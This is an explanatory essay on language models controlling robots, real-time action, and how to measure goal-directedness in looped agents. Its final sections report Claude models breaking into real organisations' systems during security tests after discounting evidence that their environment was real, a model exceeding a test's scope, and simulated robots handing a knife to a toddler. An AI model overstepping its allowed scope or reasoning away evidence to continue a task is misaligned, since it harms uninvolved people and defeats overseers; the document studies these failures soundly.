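In 2025 Meta released V-JEPA 2, which predicts a simplified description of a scene, as LeCun had proposed. It learned from more than a million hours of video without any text. Meta then trained a version on about 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm to predict how the arm's movements change the scene. V-JEPA 2 differs from a language model both in what it learned from and in how it plans.

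Suppose each kind of system has to move a cup from the left side of a table to a tray on the right, with a bottle between them.

A text-only model gets a description of a table and a list of skills the robot already has, such as "grasp the cup". It may write that sliding the cup would knock over a bottle, so the arm should lift the cup first, and then list the steps: grasp the cup, raise it above the bottle, move right, lower it onto the tray, let go. Other software turns each step into movements and reports back. If the report shows that the cup is still on the left, the model can try the grasp again. Google's SayCan, from 2022, worked much like this with a text-only model called PaLM. For each skill, SayCan multiplied PaLM's estimate that the skill would be useful by a second estimate, learned from robot data, that the skill would work in the current situation. SayCan chose a suitable series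 of skills for 84% of its instructions and completed 74% of them.

V-JEPA 2 gets a camera image and a picture of the result that its user wants. A network turns both into vectors. The program then tries out hundreds of small movements without making them, by having the system predict the vectors that would follow each one. It picks:

best movement = the a that gives the smallest distance between F(z, a) and z_goal

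Here z describes the present scene, z_goal describes the goal picture, and F is the trained predictor. Suppose the present distance is 0.58, and F predicts that moving the hand three centimetres to the left would lower it to 0.50, while moving the hand towards the cup would lower it to 0.41. The arm moves towards the cup, the camera takes a new picture, and the program starts again, all without using names for the cup or the bottle.

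In two laboratories that were new to it, the system picked up a cup and put it in the right place 80% of the time, and a box 65% of the time. But the researchers supplied a series of goal pictures, such as one with the cup in the gripper and one with the cup near its destination. Without these intermediate pictures, the system would have to search through long chains of movements, and small prediction errors would add up.

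The two methods are good at different parts of the job. A plan in words can cover an hour's work and include facts that no camera shows, such as that the cup belongs to someone who is still drinking from it, but it can't specify how far the hand should move. V-JEPA 2 can choose movements of a few centimetres, but it has no way to represent whose cup it is. The obvious way to combine them is to use a language model to choose the intermediate goals and a predictor of observations to choose the movements. This would require a way to turn "the cup in the gripper" into a goal that the predictor can use.

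Later systems have improved the predictions or used them differently. Meta's V-JEPA 2.1, from 2026, raised the success rate of a real robot's grasps by 20 percentage points. Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4, from 2025, practised *Minecraft* inside its own predictions of the game, without playing the real game during training. It obtained diamonds, which takes thousands of actions, in only 0.7% of attempts.

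On a computer, a description in words can be the same as a predicted observation. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents a language model that predicts how seven kinds of digital environment, including command lines, websites and Android phones, respond to an agent's actions. A command line responds in text, so the model's prediction can match the next observation character for character. A description of the cup as "now on the tray", however, omits whether it is about to fall off the edge.

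## Acting in real time with sight, sound and touch

If the cup does fall off the edge, it reaches the floor in about 0.4 seconds. A looped model acts only after it has generated a complete command, which can take several seconds. This delay rarely matters on a computer, because a file usually stays the same while the model works out how to edit it. It matters more with falling cups, traffic and conversations, which keep changing while the model generates its command.

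### How far a cup falls between commands

Ignoring air resistance, an object that starts at rest falls:

distance = ½ × g × t²

Here t is the time in seconds and g is 9.81 metres per second squared. The table applies the formula to the time between commands in four systems.

| Time between commands | System | Distance the cup falls |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | A looped model that takes two seconds per step | 20 metres |
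| 1/3 of a second | The largest version of RT-2, at its fastest | 55 centimetres |
| 1/30 of a second | A program that carries out GPT-6 Astra's plans on a robot | 5 millimetres |
| 1/200 of a second | The fast part of Helix, which controls Figure AI's humanoid robots | 0.1 millimetres |

Frequent commands do not guarantee a quick reaction. If a program sends a robot 30 commands a second from a plan based on a two-second-old picture, the robot will move smoothly but can miss a cup that has moved since the picture was taken.

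GPT-6 Astra, a large general model, is surprisingly good at controlling robots, but it is slow. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that it pauses for seconds at a time to work out its next movement. Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, found that its attempts in simulation averaged 7.8 minutes on one set of tasks and 28.4 minutes on another, roughly ten times as long as those of models built for robots.

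In those simulations, nothing changes unless the robot moves, so Astra could take any amount of time to reason. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes a prototype test that keeps running while Astra reasons. Astra's information about the scene was sometimes out of date by the time the robot acted on it.

### Slow planners and fast controllers

Engineers usually deal with the delay by having a large model interpret the instruction and the scene while a small, fast controller moves the joints. In Helix, which Figure AI introduced in February 2025, the large model is a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters that runs seven to nine times a second. It sends the controller a vector, rather than a sentence, summarising what the robot should do. The controller combines the latest vector with new camera images and joint positions to issue 200 commands a second,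 or about 25 for each update from the larger model.

*VICTR* (2026) reports a trial with a much slower planner. Astra first wrote a program to operate a two-armed robot, and the researchers then left the program unchanged. During each task, Astra examined the images and planned one to three seconds of movement. The program sent 30 target positions a second to the arms and could stop them for safety. Astra then looked again before planning the next movement. This works for a cup standing on a table, but if someone knocks the cup over just after a three-second movement begins, Astra can't respond until the movement ends.

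Astra can also supervise a vision-language-action model. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* describes a setup where π0.5, a model from Physical Intelligence, proposed movements and Astra corrected them before the robot carried them out. The robot did much better than when Astra worked alone, but the constant checking was expensive. Having Astra review longer stretches of movement reduced the cost.

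The language model in such a robot could still be the real agent, even though the fast controller handles quick reactions. People are built in a similar way. Reflexes in the spinal cord start to correct a stumble before the brain has worked out what happened, but we still attribute the decision to walk to the brain. However, because the controller produces the robot's quick reactions, they are no evidence of what the language model can do.

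### Models that listen while they talk

Conversation also has deadlines. People typically start to answer about 0.2 seconds after the other person stops talking. Even a single word takes longer than that to prepare, so they must plan their reply while they are still listening.

A simple voice assistant can't do this. One program waits for a silence and turns the recording into text, a language model writes an answer, and another program reads it aloud. In May 2024, OpenAI reported that its own system of this kind took 5.4 seconds on average to respond with GPT-4, while GPT-4o, which takes in and generates sound directly, took 0.32 seconds. Faster answers still leave the conversation divided into turns. If the system treats half a second of silence as the end of a turn, it will interrupt a person who pauses to remember a name.

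Moshi, a speech model that the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024, can listen and speak at the same time instead of taking turns. Every 0.08 seconds, it takes in tokens for the user's latest sounds and generates tokens for its own. When it should be quiet, it generates tokens that represent silence. If the user says "no, the other one" while Moshi is talking, those words enter its input before it finishes, so it can stop mid-sentence. Kyutai measured a response delay of about 0.2 seconds.

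An ordinary looped model computes nothing between calls. Moshi runs on a clock instead of waiting for a message to end, taking 12.5 steps a second throughout a conversation, whether or not anyone is talking. It is still a language model in a loop, and Kyutai built it from one trained only on text. The fixed pace leaves little time for reasoning, since ten seconds of silent thought would span 125 steps. A designer could pair a fast speech model with a slower model that reasons in the background, much as Helix does for movement.

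### From robot programs to robot movements

SayCan, which used a text-only model to choose among a robot's existing skills, was an early sign that training on text can help a machine act. In another Google project from 2022, Code as Policies, a language model wrote short programs for robots. When asked to put blocks in a row, it could write a program that used one function to find the blocks, calculated evenly spaced positions, and used another function to move each block. The model had learned arithmetic and programming from text, and other software handled vision and movement.

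Language models could also produce movements as plain numbers. In 2023, Suvir Mirchandani and colleagues gave models sequences of numbers that encoded movements, and the models continued the pattern. When the researchers listed earlier attempts at balancing a pole on a cart in order of success, a model could produce a better attempt. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment in which GPT-4 wrote out detailed paths for a robot's hand without any robot training. Separate software had to locate the objects, and the test covered only 30 tasks.

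PaLM-E, which Google announced in March 2023, added vectors for camera images and the robot's state to a language model's input, but it still produced plans in words. Training it on web images and text as well as robot tasks gave better robot plans than training it on robot tasks alone.

RT-2 followed in July and generated the robot's movements directly. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) compares its importance for robotics to that of GPT-3 for language. Google took models that already handled images and text and trained them further on what Williams puts at 130,000 robot demonstrations. To test whether the earlier training mattered, Google also trained a smaller version from random weights. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings, that version succeeded 9% of the time, compared with 42% for one of the same size that started from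 the existing weights. This is strong evidence that something learned from the web carried over to movement, though it doesn't show how much came from text and how much from images.

The largest version of RT-2 needed four AI chips outside the robot and issued only one to three commands a second. Newer vision-language-action models are faster and work in more places. In 2025, robots running Physical Intelligence's π0.5 tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. After training on recordings from about 100 other places, π0.5 did nearly as well in new rooms as a version that had also trained in those rooms.

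In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson, who thought home robots were 15 years away, published a list of household challenges. Robots completed many of them within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. But a robot that has practised with one shirt on one table may still fail with unfamiliar laundry, so success rates on varied tasks are more informative than success on a single challenge.

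### A general model against forty robot models

Zhang and colleagues report such rates for RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark with 42 tasks for a two-armed robot. They compared Astra with 40 models built for robots. Astra received images, the positions of the arms, a description of the task and its scoring, and general advice. It chose each target position, and ordinary geometric software calculated the joint angles needed to reach it, without a trained controller. The table compares Astra with the best specialised model, DM0.5, and Xiaomi-Robotics-1.

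| Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied objects and scenes | 30.5% | 11.0% | 17.0% |
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% | 3.6% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 6.6% |
| Many steps | 8.3% | 19.5% | 23.7% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% | 13.9% |

Astra did best on tasks where it had to work out what to do. It succeeded 60% of the time at arranging digits into the largest possible number, while no specialised model got above 5%. But it succeeded only 2% of the time at building a tower, compared with 79% for the best specialised model. In one attempt, Astra knocked over the tower while reaching for the next block. It also missed an object on a moving conveyor belt.

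The comparison slightly favours Astra, because the specialised models did not get the task descriptions. The result also doesn't apply to language models in general, since GPT-5.5, with the same instructions and software, succeeded only 0.9% of the time. Astra was trained on images as well as text, possibly including recordings of robots, so its success is not evidence that training on text alone is enough.

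Even the leading scores are low, but the step limit caused many of the failures. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports 81.9% on RoboDojo when Astra could study demonstrations beforehand and use up to ten times the usual number of steps. The extra steps alone roughly tripled its success rate, because Astra often detected a failed grasp and tried again.

Demonstrations had mixed effects. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, one example from a different layout lowered success from 22.9% to 17.9%, or to 12.9% when the example was written in words. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on five other tasks, images, written steps and recorded movements together raised success from 64% to 86%, but images alone did not help. Astra may copy positions from an example too literally when the layout differs, but neither study tested this directly.

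Astra can also adapt when its controls or camera images are altered. Zhang and colleagues took eight situations it had already solved and reversed the directions of its coordinates, so that a command to move forward moved the arm back. Astra succeeded in four, and in one of these it noted that it had forward and back reversed. It succeeded in all eight when the camera images were upside down. The coordinate test is further evidence against Sutton's claim that language models do not adjust to surprises.

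### A humanoid in new rooms

A robot in an unfamiliar home has to walk and look around as well as grasp objects. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 25, 2026) tests language models on this with a simulated humanoid that has two three-fingered hands. Each model practised each task five times and could keep only the notes and programs it wrote. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

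GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra made no mistakes on a toy piano or an abacus. Every model always walked the robot to its goal without moving a package it was supposed to leave alone. But in 90 attempts, the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. Cloth changes shape as a hand lifts it and a plate must go into its slot at the right angle, whereas a piano key moves the same way every time.

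On real robots, an error can break something. Zhang and colleagues stopped their tests with physical arms after Astra repeatedly gave unsafe commands, some of which damaged equipment. Zhou and colleagues had a success rate of 40% on real robots, and some attempts took about 20 minutes. Astra reliably picked things up and put them down but failed some tasks completely. In a simulated task, it opened a drawer to put a bowl inside, and the open drawer blocked the way to the bowl. A person would probably have picked up the bowl first. Longer trials, which helped greatly in simulation, are also less practical on real robots because motors wear out and spills can't be undone.

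Claude's results with a robot dog suggest that writing software for a robot is an easier problem. In *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 worked without help and was about 20 times faster than the quickest human team on the tasks that people had finished the previous August. Opus 4.1 had got stuck trying to connect to the robot at that time. Much of this work was ordinary programming, and Ilie and colleagues say language models are far from having solved robotics.

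### What language contributed

In *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports*, a review of 105 papers on robots and simulated agents that use language, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a robot's success alone doesn't justify crediting its language model. Suppose a company gives its robot a new language model, a better camera and more recorded movements, and the robot goes from clearing 40% of tables to 60%. Any of the three changes could explain the gain.

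Guo and colleagues therefore look at what language does in each system.

| What language does | Example |
|---|---|
| Defines the task | Turning a spoken request into a goal for a planner |
| Describes the surroundings | Labelling places on a robot's map |
| Chooses and orders existing skills | SayCan |
| Changes later behaviour after new evidence | Retrying after a report that a grasp failed |
| Helps produce the movement | Code as Policies, RT-2 |

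Each role needs its own test. For SayCan, Google replaced the language model, PaLM, with a weaker one, FLAN, and left everything else unchanged. The share of instructions that the system completed fell from 74% to 61%, so the language model mattered. But both versions relied on the same learned skills, and a better language model could not have added a new one, such as opening a jar.

Language's contribution is harder to isolate in RT-2, because one network handles the words, images and movements. Guo and colleagues warn against assuming that language has a firmer connection to the world in such a system just because it is closer to the motors. RoboDojo's scores have the same limitation. Astra scored 22.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 0.9% with the same software, so most of the difference must come from the models, but we can't tell from the scores whether Astra's advantage comes from language, vision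 or a better sense of geometry.

Of the 105 papers, 85 included a comparison that isolated at least one claimed role of language. Only 30 followed a result through to a revised decision and a new attempt. The second kind of evidence matters more for deciding whether a looped model is an agent, because a written admission of a mistake has no effect unless the robot then acts differently.

### Passing the butter

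The robots discussed so far often failed because of their hands. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) avoided this difficulty to test the planner, using a robot without arms built on the wheeled base of a robot vacuum cleaner. The robot's own software mapped the room and avoided obstacles. The language model could call tools to drive, turn, take a photograph, view the map, go to a point on it, or send a message. The main task was to fetch butter from the kitchen for someone in the building, and *Butter-Bench* also tested five parts of this task separately.

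Each model tried each task five times. Three people controlled the robot with the same tools through a web page, without knowing the tasks or the building in advance.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best result by any model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages by the entrance | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which package contains the butter | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the user has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 0% | 100% |
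| Wait until the user confirms taking the butter | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in stretches of at most four metres | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| Complete the whole delivery | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Average | 40% | | 95% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average of the six models. A related Google model with extra training for robots scored only 27%, so the extra training did not help with this kind of work.

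The failures varied. Claude Opus 4.1 correctly suspected that a paper bag held the butter, turned to get a better view, lost track of which way it was facing and gave up. Grok 4 announced a delivery and returned to its charging station six seconds later, before the user could have taken anything. Several models planned routes straight through walls. In other trials, a model drove towards some stairs to photograph them as a warning and went over the edge.

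Faster control would not have prevented most of these mistakes. When models succeeded, they finished sooner than people, partly because the tools suited the models better. With five attempts per task, each percentage is rough, but the difference between 40% and 95% is too large to be chance. These models are now more than a year old. The perfect record at walking to a goal in Artificial Analysis' tests suggests that newer models navigate better, but those tests did not include waiting for a person or noticing that someone had left.

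Later evidence shows that a model's good judgement in text may not carry over to controlling a robot. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first described in writing and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written versions. In control of the robot, Haiku 5.5 brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 simulations. Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the situations to expose failures, so the rate in an ordinary home would be lower. They found that the models often misunderstood their surroundings. A model controlling a robot has to notice the toddler and the knife for itself, without a written description that mentions them.

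### Working without supervision

A person can leave a looped model to work on a program for days, but can't yet trust a robot to work alone like that. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, a survey from November 2026, ranks robots on six levels of independence, from 0, where a person controls every movement, to 5, where the robot can cope anywhere. The survey places current vision-language-action models at level 3. They can follow spoken instructions through several steps, but a person must be ready to step in when they ask for help. A robot at level 4 would complete whole missions, recover from routine failures and recognise when to stop, with nobody on site.

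The survey finds no evidence that any system has sustained unattended operation at level 4 across a broad, explicitly tested domain. Driverless taxis can run for long periods, but they do a single job on roads their owners have chosen. A general household robot would have to load dishwashers, avoid toddlers and deal with whatever else it found. The survey's conclusion applies only to published evidence, so it doesn't rule out an unpublished system that can operate this way, and it doesn't show that building one is impossible.

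### What touch adds

Cameras miss some of what a robot needs to know. A full carton can look exactly like an empty one until somebody lifts it. When a robot pushes a tube into a hole, its own hand may hide the point of contact, and a tube jammed against the rim can look much like one about to slide in. Force sensors measure how hard the tube pushes back and in which direction. Soft fingertips can also show where the pressure is, because their surface dents and stretches. People's ratings of how strongly they connect a word with touch don't include any of this information about weight, force or pressure.

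In *GPT-6-Astra Understands Touch and Outperform Vision-Tactile-Language-Action Models*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested Astra on this task in simulation, with and without touch. Both versions received camera images and the robot's position, and faced the same 100 starting arrangements. Before the test, Astra studied expert demonstrations and wrote itself a guide suited to the information it would receive.

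Astra succeeded 99% of the time with touch and 31% without it. In a typical failure without touch, it pushed down, pulled back and pushed again with little change in the angle. With touch, it chose what to test, like the babies in LeCun's example, and learned from small pushes which way the tube could move. In one attempt, pushes straight down and to the left stretched the fingertips' surface, so it pulled back both times. A push to the right met less resistance, so Astra continued until the tube was in.

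Zhou and colleagues compared several ways of giving Astra information about touch, with 100 attempts for each.

| What Astra received | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Camera images | 14% |
| Touch only | 16% |
| Camera images and pictures from the touch sensors | 30% |
| Camera images and written force readings | 50% |
| Camera images, touch pictures and written readings | 48% |

Written numbers worked better than pictures of the same contact, probably because Astra has seen a great many numbers but few pictures from touch sensors. A system can therefore use touch without a special channel for it, but it still needs a sensor, because Astra could not have learned from earlier reading that this particular tube was stuck on its left side.

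Inserting a tube also suits a slow model, because a jammed tube stays where it is while the model works out what to try next. If an egg starts to slip, a fast controller has to tighten the grip, because the egg will already be safe or broken by the time the language model receives the sensor reading.

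## Testing whether goals and beliefs explain what a looped model does

When GPT-6 Astra pulls a jammed tube back and pushes it to the right, an observer may say that the model wants the tube in the hole and believes the left side is stuck. People explain one another's actions this way, but they also say that a thermostat wants the room to be warmer.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what a system will do. From the physical stance, one predicts a chess computer's moves by following the currents in its circuits. From the design stance, one works out what its program does. From the intentional stance, one assumes that it wants to win and can see that its queen is in danger, and so expects it to move the queen. For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as if it had them predicts its behaviour better than simpler descriptions do. The rule "it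 switches on below 20 degrees" is already enough to predict everything a thermostat does. When a looped model is fixing a program, nobody could predict its next command from its billions of weights, but by assuming that it wants the tests to pass, one can predict quite well that it will run them again after an edit.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini relied on this kind of reasoning when they attributed a goal to Isabella. The reasoning does not specify how much better the prediction has to be, and researchers have since tried to measure that.

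### Scoring a goal by how well it predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. In their example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which contains cheese, and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. An observer with no theory about the mouse gives each direction a probability of 0.5. An observer who assumes that the mouse is after cheese, but sometimes gets it wrong, can give the cheese's direction 0.8. The score is the average improvement in the logarithm of the predicted probability:

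score = (0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. The method tries every level of competence and keeps the one that predicts behavior best, so an imperfect agent can still count as having a goal.

The score falls when a goal is easy to reach by accident. MacDermott and colleagues simulated an agent heading for a goal on a grid, and its score fell as they enlarged the goal from one square to four. A system also scores zero for anything it can't affect, so a thermostat scores zero if the room stays warm by itself.

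The result depends heavily on what the observer measures. Any system that always responds the same way to the same input gets the maximum score for the "goal" of producing those responses. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that scoring a language model on the text it produces would be uninformative. Running the model in a loop helps because its text then has effects outside the text itself, such as a repaired file, that an observer can score instead.

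### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. The system must be able to find out about the change, by experience or by being told. A rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly blocks the water as well as any valve, but the paper does not count the rock as an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

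The invented example below applies both approaches. A thermostat and a looped model each control a heating and cooling unit with two commands, "heat" and "cool". At every reading, the room is equally likely to be too cold or too warm. Then an electrician crosses the wires, so each command does the opposite.

| System | Right choices before | Score before | Right choices after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
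| Thermostat | 100% | 0.69 | 0% | 0.69 |
| Looped model, once it has noticed the change | 95% | 0.49 | 95% | 0.49 |

The thermostat keeps its perfect score while it makes the room steadily worse. MacDermott and colleagues count a system that always does the worst thing as just as goal-directed as one that always does the best thing, because the goal still predicts its behaviour. They mention that one could make the score negative in such cases. Kenton and colleagues' definition distinguishes the thermostat from the model, because the thermostat carries on as before, while the model reads that the room cooled after a command to heat it and switches commands.

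It can do this only if the harness keeps the earlier readings. Real models sometimes adapt like this, as GPT-6 Astra did when researchers reversed a robot arm's controls.

Kenton and colleagues add that a thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the wiring, so the thermostat and its design process together do count as an agent. They treat most systems trained by reward the same way. Training in different surroundings would have produced different behaviour, but the finished system usually can't adjust. A looped model seems to be an exception, because a result or a sentence in its prompt can change what it does even though its weights are also fixed.

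Similar experiments can distinguish an agent's goals from the means it uses to reach them. Kenton and colleagues put their mouse on ice, where it may slip in the wrong direction. The mouse takes the ice into account only because where it ends up determines whether it gets the cheese. If it were equally likely to get the cheese anywhere, changes in the ice would no longer affect its choice. A researcher could likewise tell a looped model that a program's tests are broken and irrelevant to the user. If the model still works to make them pass, passing tests has become a goal in itself.

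### Where the agent ends

The verdict on the thermostat changed when we considered its designers. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that the verdict on every system changes in this way. They start from four conditions for agency: a boundary between the system and its surroundings, actions that originate inside the boundary, a goal, and behaviour that adapts in pursuit of the goal. They argue that whether a system meets any of these conditions depends on choices the observer makes first, which they call a reference frame.

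For the model that controls the heating, where the observer draws the system's boundary matters most. If the system includes only the weights, it doesn't adapt, because the same prompt always leads to the same probabilities. If it also includes the stored readings, it changes its behaviour after the wires are crossed. The observer also has to choose which goals to count, because even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. Dennett's appeal to usefulness is one rule for dismissing such goals.

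Abel and colleagues give a philosophical argument, not a formal proof, and they go too far in calling these choices arbitrary. If we draw the boundary around the model and its records, we can predict what happens after the rewiring, while a boundary around the weights leaves out the readings that explain the switch. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but a passenger's speed relative to the train is still a definite number. If Abel and colleagues are right, people who disagree about whether the agent is the weights, one run or the whole system may each be giving a correct answer for a different boundary.

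### Whether models use the abilities they have

A model that builds a poor tower of blocks may lack the skill, or it may have the skill and not bother to use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated these possibilities by testing each part of a task alone. They then simulated how well the model would do if it used all of its abilities, and calculated:

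goal-directedness = (actual result − result of random choices) / (result its abilities allow − result of random choices)

Suppose random choices produce a tower 15 centimetres tall, the model's abilities would allow 18 centimetres, and it builds one of 17. Its goal-directedness is 2/3, because it achieved 2 of the 3 centimetres it could have added to the random result. A clumsy model can still score 1 if it builds the tallest tower its abilities allow.

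Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in a text-only simulated world with three to five blocks. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The model could measure the blocks any number of times, but a reading for a 10-centimetre block was typically off by about a centimetre. Averaging four readings would halve that error.

Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and continued without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results only somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

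The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score measures something fairly stable. But it covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers also train models to keep answers short and finish promptly, so a model that skips a measurement may be pursuing those goals instead. The tests date from spring 2025 and left out models that reason at length, because these often made up the simulated world's responses. The results are therefore a poor guide to how persistent current models are.

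*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that scores based on behaviour also become unreliable when goals are vague or several agents interact. A false belief can make an agent look as if it has no goal. For example, someone who wants to catch a train may walk away from the station because they are wrong about where it is.

### A wrong map or a missing goal

To tell these apart, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined the internal activity of gpt-oss-20b, a text-only OpenAI model, as it navigated mazes written in text characters. They fitted probes to this activity to recover a rough map of where the model placed itself, the walls and the goal, then checked its moves against the map.

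On average, 82.5% of the moves were the best ones on the recovered map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 57.9% were right on the map. This suggests that many of the model's errors came from an inaccurate internal map, though with only four possible moves, some would match by chance. About 87% of the moves were the best ones in the real maze, slightly more than on the recovered map, so the probes probably missed some of the model's information about the maze.

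When Arghal and colleagues placed a key in a maze with no door to unlock, the same model also picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves led towards it. They suspect this behaviour comes from an association learned in training, since keys usually matter in games. A defender of the role-play account could say the model was continuing a familiar kind of story.

In October 2026, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, used the same model to measure how far its actions depart from its own beliefs. Their measure is:

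gap = expected value of the best action, given the beliefs − expected value of the chosen action, given the beliefs

Suppose a model is 80% sure that a door on its right is open. Getting through is worth 1, walking into a closed door is worth 0, and going left is worth 0.3. Going right has an expected value of 0.8, so a model that goes left has a gap of 0.5.

Okcu and colleagues analysed 3,194 decisions in one maze with a key and a locked door. They used probes to estimate the model's beliefs and inferred from its choices how much it valued each position. The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to act at once and 0.268 when it could reason first. However, the recovered beliefs were less precise after reasoning. The probes placed the model within one square of its true position 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% of the time afterwards.

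These gaps are rough estimates because the inferred values predicted only 29.2% of new choices without reasoning and 45.2% with it, compared with 25% for guessing. The gap may therefore have shrunk partly because the values fitted the choices made with reasoning better.

Other results from the study don't depend on the inferred values. In three cases where the model walked into a wall, Okcu and colleagues asked it separately whether that direction was blocked, and it correctly answered yes. They also tracked the model's preferred move as it reasoned. The preferred move changed 682 times, but only 14 of those changes came with a change in whether the model's answers about the maze were correct, so the model rarely changed its choice because it had corrected a fact.

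Inserting a sentence into the model's reasoning had far more influence. When the sentence said that the model's second choice was right, the model always switched if it had given its original move a probability below 70%. Even when that probability was 95% or above, it switched 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6% of cases.

People also act against what they know, such as when they reach for a light switch during a power cut, so a few such cases in a model don't refute the claim that it has beliefs. But Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini require beliefs and desires that combine to cause action, so a correct belief that has no effect on what the model does isn't enough.

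### A simulation that turned out to be real

A model's beliefs about whether its surroundings are real can have serious consequences. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, after a search that eventually covered about 481 million transcripts. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

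Anthropic found that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide what they were doing. Some initial doubt was reasonable, because such tests usually are simulations. Suppose a model is 99% sure that it is in a simulation, then sees something ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The probability that its surroundings are real rises from 1% to about 9%, and a second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength raises it to about 50%. A careful agent would stop and ask well before that point, because breaking into a real company does far more harm than abandoning a test.

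The intentional stance allows more than one explanation. The models may have sincerely believed that nothing was real and acted sensibly on that false belief. Or they may have believed it partly because accepting the evidence would have meant stopping the task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) supports the second explanation, naming both motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task as problems.

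Another case suggests that a false statement about internet access is not the whole explanation. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a security test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. But how real a situation appears does seem to matter. *The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models in invented scenarios and found that how real the scenario was made to seem strongly influenced how often they misbehaved.

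The models in these incidents received evidence that a sentence in their instructions was false. They failed mainly in how they weighed that evidence and in what they were willing to risk. A simulated company and a real one can send exactly the same text reply, but a camera would not have helped much, since a fake website can also look just like a real one. A human security tester works through a screen too, but has other sources, such as a colleague to phone or a contract that names the target. A looped model has only the sources its harness provides, so one false sentence in its instructions can strongly affect what it does.

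### Goals that come from reward

Measures of behaviour don't explain how a model could have acquired a goal of its own. Patrick Butlin suggests an answer in *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* (2024). He argues that artificial systems that learn from reward meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency, because they interact with their surroundings and learn to choose outputs for their consequences. He thinks systems that also use a model of their surroundings to search ahead can act for reasons.

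Text prediction doesn't meet the minimal conditions because, as Sutton pointed out, predicting a text doesn't change it. Training on people's ratings of answers comes closer, and training on long tasks with tools fits much better. If a model opens the right file, finds the bug and gets the tests to pass, the reward strengthens the early step of opening that file because of what it led to. Butlin's account gives a reason to treat many looped models as minimal agents, even if a base model is not one.

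Training rewards success at thousands of different tasks, so the model may learn a general tendency to complete whatever task its prompt sets. This would explain how it can pursue a goal that never came up in training. If the reward depends only on completion, training could also produce the recklessness that Anthropic described.

The weights also stop changing after training. Kenton and colleagues would usually attribute the agency to the training process, unless the finished model can still adjust. A defender of Butlin's account could reply that the model keeps the goals it acquired, just as people keep most of their goals on a day when they learn nothing.

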